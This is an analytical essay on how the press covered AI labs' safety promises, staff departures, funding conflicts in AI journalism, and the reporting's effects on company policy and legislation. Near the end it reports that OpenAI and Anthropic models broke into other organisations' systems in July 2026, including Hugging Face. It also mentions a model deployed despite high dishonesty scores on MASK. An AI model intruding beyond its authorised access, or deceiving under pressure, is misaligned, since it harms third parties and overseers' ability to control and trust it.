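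The parliamentarians' signatures made an old complaint newsworthy again, but the new evidence came from TIME's questions. PauseAI's main complaint in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* was that Google would not say whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google later told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after releasing it. It also named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

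Fortune's report was misleading on this point. Nolan printed Google's statement that the institute checks Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, "as part of our development process", but didn't mention that the institute received Gemini 2.5 after the public did. Fortune and TIME also both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024 instead of May. An April article by Nolan and Kahn had given the right month, so Nolan may have taken the wrong date from TIME or from press material that both outlets used.

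PauseAI's case for a breach is stronger on outside testing than on the late model card. Companies agreed in Seoul to report their models' capabilities publicly, but the text set no deadline, and PauseAI claims only that the late card violated "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks before release. Google had also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments, and it took five months and several requests to get an answer.

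Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and chose Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The letter therefore isn't evidence that the signatories had compared the labs and found Google the worst.

### Teams that companies broke up

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team got much more dramatic coverage than its size would suggest. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news in February 2026, reporting that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams in the preceding weeks. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission.

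Other outlets disagreed about whether this was a safety team. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, called it a team for communicating the mission to the public and staff, but the story's web address describes a focus on "safe and trustworthy" AI development. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, placed the closure next to that of the Superalignment team. Çıtak also dated the closure to the Wednesday when the news broke, though Platformer had said "recent weeks". Ebrahim mentioned the closure right after the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement, which makes the two look like parts of one decision.

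If the Mission Alignment team only did communications, readers can infer little about safety from its closure. But Miles Brundage had said in 2024 that he was helping to move some projects there from the AGI Readiness team. A reporter could have asked what happened to those projects, which matters more than whether to call Mission Alignment a "safety team".

Axios's 2024 story on OpenAI's Superalignment team mentioned as background that Google and Meta had also dispersed safety and responsibility teams. A story about OpenAI would naturally treat other companies that way, so this alone doesn't show a double standard. Comparing two of OpenAI's own teams is more informative. OpenAI had publicly pledged compute to Superalignment, and one of the team's leaders resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety, which gave reporters a critic to quote. Mission Alignment had no such pledge and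 its leader stayed with a new title, so reporters mostly had a reorganisation to describe.

### xAI's framework and its former staff

xAI set a deadline for itself and missed it. In a draft safety framework of 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version "within three months". The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", so it did not apply to any model xAI had at the time. The Midas Project noticed that 10 May had passed without an update, and Çelebi (2025) reported this in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

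xAI's final framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, a little over three months late. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher calls it six months late. That is correct only if the delay is measured from February, when the Seoul signatories were supposed to have frameworks ready, and if xAI's draft doesn't count as a framework.

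Gallagher's more serious allegation is that xAI broke its August framework, which she says barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. If Gallagher reads the framework correctly, this is a clearer case than most of the allegations against OpenAI, since it involves a numerical limit, a date and a published result.

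However, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says the biggest change from the draft to the final version was the loss of test thresholds. The two critics may mean different kinds of threshold, or disagree about whether the MASK figure was binding. The framework's introduction doesn't resolve this, because it refers to thresholds that xAI "may utilize". A reporter would have to establish what the rule required before writing that xAI had broken it.

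Accounts from inside xAI came in February 2026, by which time half of its founding team had left. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had just left, had led research and safety. His job makes his departure relevant to safety work but is not evidence that he left because of it. Two other former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one calling safety a "dead org at xAI" and the other saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The second also said Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship.

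"Zero safety" can't be literally true if xAI was running the tests and filters it described in its Grok 4 card. The source may have meant that nobody with power cared about the results, a serious charge that needs an example. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* includes Musk's explanation that some people had to go in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". He also replied that "everyone's job is safety". MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), on the site of a cryptocurrency exchange, turned the "dead org" remark into reports that Musk had "dismantled" the safety department, a more definite claim than the quotation supports.

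In June, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, made a more specific allegation. His lawsuit, filed in a California court, claims that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained about safety, and before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). These are one side's claims. Emails and calendars could confirm the complaints and the planned presentation, but the reason for the dismissal would be harder to prove.

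xAI's documents have since changed. In the card for Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026, xAI states that its results come from the final deployed version of the model unless it says otherwise. Someone who relied only on the 2025 coverage would not know that xAI now publishes such cards.

### Why OpenAI gets so much attention

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of articles about safety departures and broken promises at each lab. Search results are a poor substitute, because they can favour famous names and include many rewrites of the same report. A useful count would cover outlets and dates chosen in advance and group rewrites with the original. It would also compare the number of stories with how many models each company released and how many safety staff it had. Without such a count, it is reasonable to think that OpenAI gets a larger share of the coverage, but how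 much larger is unknown.

OpenAI's unusually specific promises, such as the 20 percent pledge, partly explain why coverage differs between labs. The Google and xAI cases fit this explanation, since both companies had promised to publish safety information or set themselves a deadline.

OpenAI has also lost many senior people who could describe it from inside. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* lists John Schulman, who left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, who left that November and later joined Mira Murati's new company. But xAI's case suggests that the number of departures doesn't fully explain the difference in coverage. xAI lost half its founders, yet the harshest accounts of it came from two people who would not give their names. Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders and others have criticized OpenAI publicly, so reporters can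 question them again when a new story breaks.

Court documents can explain only the later coverage. The Musk trial produced sworn testimony in 2026, but Fortune's report on compute, Vox's on exit contracts and The Washington Post's on GPT-4o were all published in 2024 and relied on sources or leaks. If anything, the lawyers took some of their questions from the earlier reporting.

A lab's fame also affects its coverage. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, so a story about it needs little introduction. But fame can't be the whole explanation, because Google got the headlines for a delay even though OpenAI had delayed for exactly as many days, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew many more views than Leike's from OpenAI.

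Individual reporters may have more influence than any of this. Nolan wrote or co-wrote all four of the Fortune articles on late model cards, and the ones on xAI's founders and GPT-5.3-Codex. The press may seem to be watching several labs partly because one reporter covers them all. Reporters with good contacts at one company also tend to find more stories there, but since their sources are often anonymous, outsiders can't measure how much this favours or harms OpenAI.

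### Anthropic's reputation

Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to make its retreats bigger news. Gallagher compares four companies and calls Anthropic's case the most important, "not because it's the worst" but because it shows that a company can weaken its commitments without breaking any law. She criticises Anthropic for publishing a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its more detailed promises in a document that was not legally binding. She judges xAI's conduct more harshly, under the heading "Ignoring the rules", but gives Anthropic more space.

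The same reputation can also earn Anthropic a more sympathetic hearing. Its staff appear in stories about xAI as experts on good practice, and many reports on its abandoned promise to pause used its own explanation. Gallagher's best evidence on that promise comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a slowdown. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A company this candid gives critics material that a more secretive one would keep to itself.

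It is hard to say which effect is larger. Testing this would require two labs to do the same thing at about the same time, as OpenAI and Google did when they published model cards late. No other lab made a similar reversal around the time of Anthropic's biggest ones.

### Companies that promise little

If reporters look mainly for broken promises, a company can avoid critical coverage by making no promises. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments, according to the text held by AGORA, and no Chinese developer was among the twelve companies that METR listed in December 2025 as having published a safety framework. A reporter can't accuse DeepSeek of breaking those commitments, however little it publishes about risk.

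Meta signed the same White House and Seoul commitments as Google and has published a framework. Fortune's model card stories focused less on Meta than on Google because Meta had published a card, though a poor one.

Making a promise doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the safety commitments in Seoul and then failed to publish a framework, which is a clearer breach than a late model card. None of the Fortune and TIME articles on late cards in 2025 mentions this, though several list other companies that had fallen short. Those articles were about reports on particular models, which partly explains the omission. American and British reporters may also have fewer sources at Chinese companies, and their readers may be less interested in those companies.

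The usual measures may also suit Chinese companies badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades, but the institute cautioned that it was scoring norms, such as self-governance, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulated advanced AI, so companies there relied less on voluntary promises. To cover DeepSeek fairly, a reporter would therefore first check whether it had followed Chinese law and what it had tested before release, and then compare its published promises with Anthropic's.

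## Money, lawsuits and other conflicts of interest in the coverage

Many reporters who investigate AI labs work for publishers that sell content to those labs or are suing them. Others are paid by donors who think AI is dangerous. Such a tie doesn't make a story false, but readers need to know about it and may reasonably ask whether it changed the coverage.

### Who paid the NBC reporter

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston, founder of one of them, the Midas Project, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that OpenAI wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to". Watchdog groups depend on former employees, and a demand like this could discourage those people from talking.

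OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the facts. Tani (2025) revealed the dispute in Semafor in December 2025, in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The NBC reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that pays journalists to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Tarbell's donors include the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index and was among the groups in NBC's story. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

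OpenAI was right that readers should have known this from the start. But the donation was a poor reason to doubt the subpoenas. Nathan Calvin of Encode had already described his in public, and Fortune covered his account. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, did not deny the subpoenas but played them down as routine fact-finding. The disagreement was over OpenAI's motive, and a reporter's sympathies could matter more there. Tani calls the subpoenas "legal threats", which is closer to the critics' view than to Kwon's.

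OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said it was "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

### Tarbell's donors and its rules

Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up to manage the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tani says the foundation has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also names the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It connects all these donors to effective altruism, a movement in which many members believe AI could destroy humanity. civictech.guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists smaller donors, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller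 Foundation.

Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". It says it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, not their ideology. These rules address donors who order stories, but donors can still influence coverage indirectly, because paying for more AI reporters will produce more stories about AI's risks even if the donors never speak to an editor.

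The donors seem to have wanted this. Open Philanthropy filed a $575,000 grant, partly for the fellowship, under "growing and empowering the community" of people who work on global catastrophic risks. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, Tarbell argued that newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI "with the urgency required" unless someone intervened.

The Future of Life Institute's connection to the NBC story was weaker than OpenAI's complaint suggests. The institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes a $150,000 grant for a different programme, which funds reporting by established journalists. There is still a conflict of interest, because a donation to one programme can free up money for another. The institute also suggested subjects for the reporting, such as "the inner workings of leading AI companies" and lobbying over AI policy. This gave it more influence over reporters' topics than Tarbell's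 statements about the fellowship suggest, but not control over their conclusions.

### What the newsrooms did

Bloomberg, The Verge, The Information and the Los Angeles Times have hosted Tarbell fellows, and TIME has hosted four. Tarbell pays fellows $75,000 to $120,000, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, which makes hosting them financially attractive. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom that can't otherwise afford an AI reporter has a reason to keep the funder happy, even if the funder makes no demands.

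People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. None would discuss it on the record. Tani disclosed that Semafor had taken a fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He gave no reason. He praised the fellows' scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thought editors might want to "think twice" about reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

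Tani struggled to find anyone without a stake in the matter. An expert on media ethics declined to comment to him because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Naina Bajekal, who defended the funding on behalf of Coefficient Giving, was a former executive editor of TIME.

Tarbell kept growing after the dispute. By October 2026 its partner newsrooms included NPR, CBS News, TechCrunch and Fortune. TechCrunch and Fortune have published many of the main stories about broken safety promises, but a partnership doesn't show that Tarbell paid for any of them. In October Tarbell also announced it would give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Semafor's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the centre as "close to the AI safety movement".

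The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR will separately receive another $250,000 (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Newton founded Platformer, which broke the news about OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. Creative Writing News lists him on the panel that judges applications for Tarbell's reporting grants. The podcast grant came from a different programme, so his place on the panel doesn't suggest that he helped to choose his own podcast, but listeners should know about both roles. The editor of the newsletter Understanding AI, who is on the same panel, announced in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that subscribers' money would now pay a reporter whom Tarbell had supported.

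### Funders with other aims

Some funders want less attention paid to the risk of extinction. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalism, $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists and turn debate towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". The foundation was trying to influence coverage as much as Tarbell's donors were. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* complains that Big Tech is "capturing media through grantmaking". The centre gives its fellows up to $25,000 each and now requires them to plan how their findings will reach communities and policymakers.

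OpenAI funds journalism as well. In September 2026, it promised another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships in local news, half in cash and half in credits for its products. It is the only funder of this round, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A newspaper that relies on those credits to build its tools would have something to lose if it fell out with OpenAI. Showing that this affects coverage would require finding stories that the newspaper softened or dropped.

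### Licences and the New York Times lawsuit

Many publishers sell AI companies the right to use their articles. According to *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026), the publishers argue that the companies would otherwise take the work for nothing, and that AI models should have good information. If a publisher also investigates a company that buys its articles, its managers have a reason to avoid offending that company, especially when the licence is due for renewal.

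An outlet that has a deal with OpenAI should mention it in each article about the company, because someone reading an article a year after the deal was announced may never have seen the announcement. To look for an effect on coverage, a researcher could compare how the number of critical stories changed after the deal at that outlet and at similar outlets that never signed one. Critical stories published after the deal would not rule out an effect, since the outlet might have published more without it.

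The New York Times has the opposite incentive. It is suing OpenAI over copyright, so stories that damage OpenAI's reputation might help its position. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that a court dismissed more claims in August 2026, both in this case and in one brought by the publisher Ziff Davis. It also accuses the Times of invading users' privacy by demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations. None of this is evidence of whether the newspaper's safety reporting is accurate.

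Microsoft eventually confirmed the Times's 2024 report on the unapproved trial of GPT-4 in India, so that story was accurate whatever the newspaper stood to gain from it. But one accurate story can't show whether the lawsuit affects which stories editors pursue.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, which broadcasts a three-hour technology talk show every weekday. The price was hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a Financial Times report cited in Drop Media's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI industry dialogue* (2026). Net Influencer, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts TBPN's advertising revenue at about $5 million in 2025, with more than $30 million expected in 2026. Even a price of $200 million would be 40 times the 2025 revenue. Buyers do pay such multiples for fast-growing companies, so the price alone doesn't prove that OpenAI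 was paying for influence.

OpenAI was fairly open about its purpose. OpenAI (2026) published a message to staff in which Fidji Simo, a senior executive, wrote that the company had a responsibility to help create space for a "constructive conversation" about AI. She promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. But TBPN's team would also help with OpenAI's communications and marketing, and report to Chris Lehane, whom critics describe as the company's chief lobbyist.

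The contract contains a "Commitment to Editorial Independence", quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), that bars OpenAI from influencing the show's choice of guests or topics. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). Mowshowitz doesn't believe the arrangement can work, and Shakeel Hashim asked how the show could keep full editorial control while reporting to Lehane. Hashim edits Transformer, which belongs to Tarbell. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that the publication is editorially independent and that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so Hashim is asking readers to trust a promise much like the one he doubts. The two cases differ, however, because OpenAI owns TBPN and is one of the companies it covers.

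The contract protects the programme but can't make the hosts neutral about their employer. In OpenAI's announcement, co-host Jordi Hays sounded more like someone joining the company than someone preparing to question it. He praised its "commitment to getting this right" and spoke of moving "from commentary to real impact".

The purchase was public from the first day, so disclosure is less of a problem here than it was at NBC. Showing that the purchase affected the programme would be harder. Peter Wildeford, another critic of the deal, noted that TBPN had never been particularly critical, so friendly interviews with Altman would prove little. Alex Bores, a New York politician who supports AI regulation, suggested testing the show by inviting him on. A better test would compare how the show treated bad news about OpenAI and its competitors before and after April 2026.

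An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that concern about the conflict of interest is valid but misses the deeper change, which is that OpenAI is now closer to where people form their opinions. This may well be right, and the change would matter even if the show's hosts kept every promise in the contract.

### Too alarmed or too trusting

Conservative critics say that donors are buying frightening stories. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. The newsletter Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* goes much further and claims that Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 per article for coverage that treats AI as a "slow-motion apocalypse".

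Neither shows that the money changed the coverage. The size of the average grant doesn't show what an article contains, and investigations are expensive. The Examiner doesn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. Most of the fellows' subjects it lists, such as chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and data centre energy use, have little to do with extinction. To support the charge, someone would need to compare the fellows' work with that of colleagues on the same beat, and preferably with their own work before the fellowship, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply.

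The Pulitzer Center thinks the fear benefits the companies instead, and accuses Big Tech of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Internal marketing plans would be good evidence for this. A rise in sales after a frightening story would be weaker evidence, because the same story might also report that a model had become more capable.

Others make the opposite complaint, that reporters depend too much on the companies. In an appeal to donors, Tarbell blames a lack of money, which leads editors to neglect long investigations and follow the daily news. The writer Jasmine Sun blames a shortage of independent experts, because the labs hire so many of the people who understand AI. Both explanations suit the people who offer them, since Tarbell was raising money and Sun markets her work to readers as independent. But they could explain why a reporter might print a company's assurance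 without being able to check it.

Such assurances have misled readers. In 2023 The Verge printed Microsoft's statement about its chatbot tests in India, which didn't mention GPT-4. In 2025 Fortune printed Google's statement about British government testing of Gemini 2.5, which didn't mention that the testers got the model only after its release. Reporters have to print a company's answer, so the fault lies in not checking it. Two examples don't show how often this happens. A stronger test would be to check every assurance each outlet printed in a given year, count how many later proved false or incomplete, and see whether outlets with exclusive interviews did worse.

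The two criticisms are compatible, because a reporter can exaggerate the chance that AI will kill everyone and also too readily believe what a company says about last month's tests.

### Facts arranged to look suspicious

Mowshowitz found the New Yorker's investigation of Altman mostly fair, but thought the magazine could have cut a number of things and sometimes framed facts as more of a "gotcha" than he would like. His criticism is credible because he shares the distrust of Altman expressed in the article. He also says that, to avoid bias, he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

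Farrow and Marantz asked to interview OpenAI researchers in "existential safety", the magazine's term for work on dangers that could kill everyone, and a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Mowshowitz had some sympathy for the representative because the term isn't standard, but thought they should have understood it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that the alignment team still existed and was one of the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. Roon gave no figures and has an interest in defending the team. Still, the representative's reply is much better evidence that a spokesperson was badly prepared than that OpenAI had stopped the research.

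Farrow and Marantz acknowledge that neither Ilya Sutskever's memos nor Dario Amodei's notes contain a "smoking gun", and that readers might shrug at any one incident. Their case against Altman depends on how many incidents there are. This can be sound, because a habit of telling different people different things would show up only across many small episodes. But Sutskever and Amodei wrote down the occasions when they thought Altman had deceived someone, and had little reason to record the times he was straightforward. Readers therefore can't judge from the number of incidents how often he misled people.

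To prove that the magazine arranged facts unfairly, a critic would have to show that it left out something that changes what an incident means. Farrow and Marantz made this harder by printing many of the replies. They report, for example, that notes from the time show the director Holden Karnofsky voting against OpenAI's conversion to a capped-profit company, while the minutes record an abstention. They call this "a potential falsification of business records", but add that several employees remember him abstaining and that OpenAI supplied the minutes. They also disclose that Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law. The minutes can't settle the matter because their accuracy is in dispute, but readers have both versions and can see how much the accusation depends on the word "potential".

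## What the reporting changed at companies and in law

Companies and legislatures often act soon after a critical story, but the story may not be the reason. To show that a report had an effect, one needs a change that came after it, someone responsible for the change who cited the report or its facts, and no other cause that explains the change equally well. Ruling out other causes is usually the hardest part, because a leak, an accident and a legal deadline can all fall within the same few weeks.

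### Changes at the companies

The strongest evidence of an effect is at the top of this table and the weakest at the bottom.

| Change | Link to the reporting | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its threat to vested equity, May 2024 | Came with an apology, within a week of Vox's first report | Jason Kwon said staff had noticed the clause a month earlier |
| Google says who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, August 2025 | Answered TIME's questions | PauseAI's campaign |
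| Anthropic restores the White House commitments to its website, 2025 | Promised within hours of TechCrunch's report | Anthropic might have noticed the gap itself |
| OpenAI says its 20 percent pledge covers all safety work, July 2024 | Answered senators who had cited Fortune | OpenAI says it always meant this |
| OpenAI announces a safety committee, May 2024 | Came within two weeks of Jan Leike's criticism | OpenAI had just broken up its Superalignment team |
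| Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board, September 2026 | Critics were questioning OpenAI's safety record | A legal deadline in October |

OpenAI "backed down in the face of media coverage" over its exit contracts, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. This claim helps their case for stronger whistleblower laws, since it implies that the press succeeded where the law had offered little help, but the dates support it. Kwon's account is the main alternative explanation, but OpenAI staff were still pressing people to sign the contracts that spring.

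The change removed a large financial risk for people who left later. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon "gave up his equity" when he left Anthropic. Coxon resigned two months before that equity would have vested, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take back equity that people already owned.

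The changes at Google and Anthropic were much smaller. Google released information about tests that were already complete, and Anthropic restored its description of promises it said it had never dropped.

OpenAI may have created its safety committee to answer Leike, but it also needed someone to oversee safety after losing both heads of the Superalignment team. The committee has since gained some legal protection. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, to staff and fund the committee properly. That condition came out of a review of OpenAI's restructuring, so it owes little directly to the 2024 coverage.

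Christiano's appointment is the weakest case. *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment may have been a "PR move" made amid an uproar over safety. OpenAI announced it on 9 September, the day Coxon's resignation became news, which is too soon for that news to have prompted the recruitment. The Hugging Face attack in July is a more plausible influence. The foundation also had a legal deadline to meet, which explains why OpenAI appointed someone that autumn but not why it chose an AI safety researcher. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, came from banking and finance. Knowing when OpenAI first approached Christiano would help show what prompted the choice.

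### State laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have protected whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, three months before Vox published OpenAI's exit terms, so the story cannot have prompted it.

After OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, former employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote publicly that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Someone could accept this objection to the bill's design and still believe everything the former employees said about OpenAI.

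Wiener's next attempt became SB 53, whose whistleblower provisions resemble what the Right to Warn signatories had requested. A developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for concerns. The resemblance suggests that the signatories influenced the law but doesn't prove it, because the experts Newsom consulted after the veto also recommended protecting whistleblowers. If those experts were responding to the employees' complaints, the employees may have influenced the law through them.

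SB 53 gave the signatories much less than they wanted. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects safety warnings only when the danger meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. It also covers only employees whose work involves managing such risks, which would probably exclude a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It protects reports to authorities and managers, but not the public criticism that OpenAI's old contracts barred.

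New York's RAISE Act, which also imposes safety duties on large developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's link to the departures is weaker. The Right to Warn signatories complained that the law ignored dangers that were still legal, and most states do protect only people who report illegal conduct. But Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception, so its legislators had less reason to respond to the complaint.

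### The federal whistleblower bill

The reporting most clearly influenced legislation through the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025. His office gave AI companies' "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements" as the reason for the bill in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and cited his 2024 letter to Sam Altman. In a later release, his office announced that 22 groups supported the bill and mentioned the current and former employees who had spoken out in June 2024. One supporter, Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center, called the Right to Warn signatories "the heart and soul of accountability".

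The bill's terms also match the complaints. Whistleblower Network News explains that employees could not sign away their right to report. The bill would also protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and ask a federal court for their jobs back and double back pay.

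Grassley might have written such a bill without the reporting, since he has long worked with whistleblowers, mostly from government. But the bill's emphasis on severance terms is hard to explain without OpenAI's contracts. Whistleblowers also gave his office their letter to the securities regulator, so the press doesn't deserve all the credit. One of the bill's co-sponsors, Brian Schatz, had already relied on Fortune's reporting when he questioned OpenAI about its compute pledge.

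The sponsors' public case relied heavily on evidence from one company. Grassley's first release stated as fact that "AI companies" used restrictive agreements, while the later one referred more cautiously to their "alleged use". The contracts that Vox published were OpenAI's, and by then OpenAI had dropped the threat to equity. The bill would still have a use, because a company can reintroduce a term that it removed voluntarily.

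Sayidali and colleagues describe a newer case, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. The bill would let her take the dispute to a government agency if her warnings qualified for protection.

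In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley also sought unanimous consent in late September to pass the original bill, which the disclosures had shaped. The bill was still pending on 5 November, two and a half years after Vox's report, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

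### Coxon and the summer's incidents

The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to assess, because it came less than two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. That news came from the companies involved rather than from investigative reporting. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face revealed one of the break-ins on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July. If Congress acted because of the break-ins, its action would not be evidence that reporting on departures had any effect.

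The resignation got attention, but there is little evidence that it changed opinions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll from that autumn in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Without earlier results for the same question, from before September, the poll can't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind.

The most direct evidence of a political effect is Senator Bernie Sanders's response to Coxon's resignation. AP reported that he publicly agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though an announced bill may never become law. His comment that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger closely echoes Coxon's thread. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so the resignation probably affected his timing and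 argument more than his opinion.

Other senators moved quickly too. Six days after the resignation became news, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, John Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track a bill that would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions (News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). About two weeks later, a Republican's objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Kennedy and Grassley both asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Such requests take a senator little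 effort, so they show that the senator is interested in the subject, but not that the bill has the votes to pass.

Congress was also working on these ideas before Coxon resigned. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release on the same day as the admission, so he had probably drafted it before he knew of OpenAI's part in the attack. Suhas Subramanyam's reasons were clearer, because he cited the Hugging Face incident in August when he asked for new language on containing AI systems in the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill in the House (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

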